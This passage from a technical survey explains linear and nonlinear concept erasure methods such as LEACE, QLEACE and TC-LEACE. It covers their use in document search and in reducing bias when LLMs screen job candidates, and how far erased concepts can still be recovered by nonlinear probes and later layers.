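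The gains were largest in datasets where a single direction accounted for much of the variation between documents, as is often the case with language. Edits fitted to one collection did not worsen results on unrelated search benchmarks. But erasing the source did not help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which contributed only a few articles.

Fan and colleagues fitted the edits on the same documents they then searched. A follow-up, *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026), tested LEACE on documents it had not been fitted to. On Swiss summaries in three languages, the share of searches that found the matching document in the top ten rose from 49.2% to 96.9%. A linear probe's AUROC for language fell from 0.999 to 0.577, close to the chance level of 0.5, although a nonlinear probe could still identify the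 language. Evidently, searching by distance can work without complete erasure, as long as language no longer dominates the distances. LEACE worked equally well on the Swiss summaries when automatically discovered clusters replaced the language labels, but on US Supreme Court summaries the clusters matched the sources less closely and more information about the source remained.

A second use is in hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen job candidates and told them not to discriminate. The instruction worked in simple tests, but when the prompt included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports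 biases in the same directions and a penalty for disabled candidates.

Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing, a method related to LEACE. LEACE itself has to be fitted on vectors with concept labels, but language models produce a vector for every token, and few datasets label each token. For race and for gender, they took the difference between the average vectors of two groups of synthetic prompts, divided each component by its standard deviation and rescaled the result to length 1. At every layer and token, they then moved the vector along this direction to the midpoint between the groups. Because of the division by standard deviations, the edit does not generally make the group means equal, so the LEACE theorem does not cover it.

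In the four open models edited, the edit still reduced the difference in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually to below 1. It also reduced bias when only a college affiliation revealed a candidate's race, even though the direction had been found using explicit signals such as names. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

### What the edits show about cause

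If erasing a concept does more harm than a well-matched control, the rest of the network must depend on the directions removed. But the network may not have been using the concept itself, because other features may lie along the same directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the effect of erasing coarse part of speech on each type of word. With LEACE, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 88% to 21%, and accuracy on conjunctions and pronouns also fell sharply, while accuracy on nouns and verbs did not fall. English has few determiners, and a handful of them account for most uses, so the average vector for determiners may be close to the vector for "the". If so, erasing the category also erases much of what identifies the word.

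They also supplied the correct labels alongside the edited vectors, which should restore accuracy if losing the concept had caused the drop. After LEACE, accuracy rose to between 96.6% and 96.8%, whichever property they had erased. After INLP, it reached only 87.1% for grammatical relations. This supports the view that LEACE destroys less unrelated information. But 96.6% is higher than the unedited network's 94.1%, so the labels did more than replace the erased information. If a network is told that a word is a determiner, "the" becomes a good guess, even if the network had never represented determiners as a category.

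If erasing a concept does not change the network's behavior, that is weak evidence that the network does not use the concept. The layers after the edit are nonlinear and may still extract the concept from features that no linear classifier can detect.

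## What can still be recovered after linear erasure

Linear erasure can leave information about the concept that a nonlinear probe can still recover, which is called nonlinear leakage. For example, suppose a representation is a single number. In one class it is −1 or +1, and in the other it is −3 or +3, with the two values equally common in each class. Both class means are zero, so LEACE leaves the numbers unchanged. But a classifier that uses the absolute value can separate the classes perfectly, because it is always 1 in one class and 3 in the other.

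### Classifiers that are not linear

After R-LACE had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on GloVe word vectors to almost 50%, Ravfogel and colleagues trained two nonlinear classifiers on the same edited vectors. They used a support vector machine that compares each word with the training words by distance, and a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Both distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with over 90% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues advise feeding linearly erased vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network.

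*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2023) showed that even a linear classifier trained on guarded vectors can reveal the concept through its output. If the classifier's main task has more than two labels, a second classifier can use that output to predict the concept.

Suppose the main task in the one-number example has the labels "low", "middle" and "high", and the first classifier gives them the scores −x, 2 and x and chooses the highest. It labels −3 "low", −1 and +1 "middle", and +3 "high". The second classifier only has to check whether the label is "middle". Each score is a linear function of x, but choosing the highest is not a linear operation.

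When the main task has two labels, a linear classifier's output provably does not reveal the concept under certain assumptions. The output shows only which side of a linear boundary a vector lies on, so it cannot predict the concept if no such boundary does. LEACE does not guarantee that every boundary fails to predict the concept, because a threshold can still separate classes with equal average scores.

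### Why the concept returns in later layers

A typical neural network layer computes weighted sums and then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two ReLU units are enough to undo the erasure in the one-number example. One computes ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x). Their sum is the absolute value of x, which a linear classifier at the next layer can use.

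Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, applied LEACE to DINOv2, an image model that they were training to tell landbirds from waterbirds. They used it at the ninth layer to erase the picture's background, land or water, while all the network's weights remained trainable. At that layer, a refitted linear probe for the background reached an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within the next two layers, linear probes could again detect the background.

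LEACE had given the land and water images the same mean, but the information remained in the covariances because the two groups still varied along different directions. In a simple example, one class has points at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other has points at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), and each coordinate has the same variance in both classes. The coordinates have the same sign in the first class and opposite signs in the second, so their product identifies the class. A ReLU layer can also identify it by computing the absolute value of their sum, which is 2 in the first class and 0 in the second.

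LEACE multiplies every vector by the same matrix, so classes with different covariances will still have different covariances afterward, unless LEACE happens to remove the directions in which they differ. Concept scrubbing has the same limitation, so each layer can still use nonlinear traces of the concept.

DINOv2 was still being trained during the experiment, so its later layers may have adapted to the edit. The experiment shows that a network can recover the concept quickly, but a network with fixed weights might recover less of it.

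### Training on erased data

There is some evidence that neural networks learn from simple statistics, such as class means and covariances, before more complex patterns. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) tested whether removing these statistics would make learning harder. They used the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFARNet, which contain photographs of objects and animals, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. The concept they erased was the class label, which the networks then had to learn to predict.

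They compared four edits:

- LEACE, which gives every class the same mean.
- QLEACE, a new method that also gives every class the same covariance matrix. They prove that after this edit no quadratic predictor beats a constant guess under a convex loss. QLEACE applies a different affine map to each class, so it needs the true label of every image.
- A label-free approximation, which applies LEACE and then removes the directions in which the class covariances differ most.
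- A gradient-based edit, which adjusts the images directly until the means and covariances nearly match, while keeping them close to the originals.

The networks included simple feedforward networks (MLPs), the small convolutional network LeNet, and two modern image architectures, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2. Quirke and Belrose measured difficulty by the area under the learning curve, which plots the loss on validation images against the amount of training data. A larger area means slower learning. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 after they scaled every pixel to zero mean and unit variance.

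| Network | Unedited | LEACE | Label-free quadratic | Gradient-based quadratic | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

LEACE slowed learning in all four networks, although the slowdown for ConvNeXt was smaller than the variation between runs. Without the pixel scaling, the slowdown was about the same for every architecture, and making the networks wider did not remove it. The networks still learned, because they could use information that linear classifiers cannot detect.

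QLEACE slowed the simpler networks even more, but it made CIFAR-10 far easier for ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt's loss started high, fell sharply after about 16 passes through the data, and ended lower than on the unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. Swin's final loss was also lower than on unedited images, but its slow start kept its overall figure high. QLEACE also backfired for some two- and three-layer MLPs on CIFARNet.

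The cause is that QLEACE uses the labels. EleutherAI had already described the problem in a blog post on oracle LEACE, a variant that makes a smaller edit than LEACE by using each example's true label. For two equally common classes, it moves every example toward the other class's mean by half the difference between the means. Suppose every value in a dataset is a whole number and the class means are 4 and 4.5. Oracle LEACE adds 0.25 to every value in the first class and subtracts 0.25 from every value in the second. Both means are now 4.25, but values in the first class end in .25 and values in the second end in .75. A nonlinear classifier can therefore identify the class perfectly, even if the original values overlapped almost completely.

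Ordinary LEACE cannot add information about the label in this way because, once fitted, it computes the edited vector from the original vector alone. EleutherAI recommends ordinary LEACE for data on which someone will train a deep network, and suggests oracle LEACE mainly for networks with fixed weights, which cannot learn to exploit the traces the oracle edit leaves.

### Leakage among people with the same task label

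Conditional leakage is information about the concept that remains readable among examples with the same main-task label. A linear classifier can recover this information, unlike nonlinear leakage, even when LEACE has worked as intended.

Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, while for men the proportions are reversed. A linear score that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, regardless of gender, would average 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. LEACE makes the average of every linear score equal for women and men, so no such score can exist after the edit. Any linear score that still separates the professions on average must have different averages for women and men within at least one profession.

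He and colleagues prove this in general for a two-valued concept and a two-valued task. If the two are associated, a representation cannot be linearly guarded both across the whole population and within each task label unless it loses its linear information about the task. SPLINCE does not avoid this conflict, since it keeps the task information by design. Perfect nonlinear erasure would not avoid it either. If a representation were fully independent of gender but still informative about profession, anyone who knew the profession could learn something about gender from the representation.

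One test of LEACE used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 face photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling". The test covered 85 pairs of attributes, one serving as the task and the other as the concept to erase, and used embeddings from four image models. After LEACE, a linear probe on new images reached an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the model. A probe that was also given the task label, and could be nonlinear, reached 0.86 to 0.90 among images with the same task label.

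Most of that recovery was ordinary nonlinear leakage. On CLIP embeddings, a linear probe given the task label reached only 0.58, or 0.62 for the most strongly associated third of the pairs. Most of the 85 pairs were only weakly associated, so the conflict between the two kinds of erasure had little effect on them.

The second test used 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which shows that the patient has already been treated. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. He et al. compared LEACE with their variant, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which removes the covariance between representation and concept within each task label. TC-LEACE removes up to two directions instead of one. Fitting it requires both task and concept labels,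 but applying it requires neither.

The table gives AUROC on new images for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs.

| Prediction | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Same, linear probe only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
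| Collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The tube remains detectable from LEACE-edited embeddings among patients with the same diagnosis (second row), so the embeddings still contain information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. The first row alone could not establish this, because its AUROC of 0.804 is lower than the 0.886 obtained from the diagnosis alone.

LEACE also made collapsed lungs much harder to detect with a linear classifier, and TC-LEACE avoided about three-quarters of that loss. But TC-LEACE did not reduce conditional leakage on new images, and unlike LEACE, it does not ensure linear guardedness across the whole population.

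Part of the linear leakage came from estimation error, because only about 100 of the images used to fit TC-LEACE showed a tube but no collapsed lung. When He and colleagues fitted the edits on the same images they tested, a linear probe reached 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. This is the leakage the theorem predicts, and it is fairly small.

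TC-LEACE reduced the damage to the main task for strongly associated pairs of face attributes, but its average benefit over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

He and colleagues also tried a published method for medical embeddings that subtracts whatever a regression on the concept labels can predict. This method, which amounts to oracle LEACE, increased a nonlinear probe's AUROC within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with unedited embeddings. Much of the overall difference between images with and without a tube comes from the disease, so subtracting all of it overcorrects among patients with the same diagnosis and creates a new difference between those with and without a tube.

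### Attempts at nonlinear erasure

One response to nonlinear leakage is to run the R-LACE game on nonlinear features. A kernel is a similarity function that lets a linear method work as if each vector had many extra components, such as the products of all pairs of its original components. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) removed one direction in such an expanded space, then trained a small network to produce ordinary vectors that reflect the removal.

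The edit protected mainly against classifiers that used the kernel it was made with. On GloVe, a classifier with the same polynomial kernel predicted gender with 59% accuracy on average, but changing the kernel's settings raised this to 98%. A network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel was used for the edit. On the biographies, the edit reduced profession accuracy only slightly, from 76.9% to 74.2%.

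Density matching aims to make the entire distributions of the classes identical. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, search for an orthogonal projection that minimises a distance between the class distributions. With the kernels they use, this distance is zero only when the distributions are identical. In practice they can only reduce an estimate of the distance, so the method has no guarantee against nonlinear probes. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The best results came from erasing the concept linearly first, because density matching alone tended to leave some difference between the class means.

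In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train two networks together. An encoder turns the original vector into an edited one, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the original from the edited vector and the concept label. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the encoder does not need to preserve it. A penalty on statistical dependence between the edited vector and the label pushes the encoder to remove information about the label.

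They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the edited vector is independent of the concept, then the edited vector contains all the other information in the original. The theorem assumes this independence, but training is not guaranteed to achieve it. It also assumes that the information worth keeping is independent of the concept, which is false for the biographies because gender and profession are associated. In simulations, however, small violations of this second assumption caused only small losses.

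The table compares results on BERT representations of the biographies, where the baseline for gender is again 53.5%. Obliviator is another recent nonlinear method that Simai and colleagues compared with their own. The figures come from two papers that used different probes, so small differences mean little.

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
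| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, using profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The encoder and decoder preserved much more information about profession than the other methods at similar gender accuracy. With representations from the language model DeepSeek, Simai and colleagues kept profession accuracy at 76.3% while gender accuracy was about 57%.

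The LEACE paper conjectures that nonlinear erasure is intractable in general. The results from recent methods do not refute this, because they show only that particular probes failed on particular datasets. A new classifier might still recover the concept, as happened in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments with adversarial training. A general guarantee would require showing that distributions over hundreds of dimensions are identical, which no finite sample can establish without further assumptions. The recent methods do suggest that, on some datasets, erasure can defeat the usual nonlinear probes while keeping most of the information needed for the main task.
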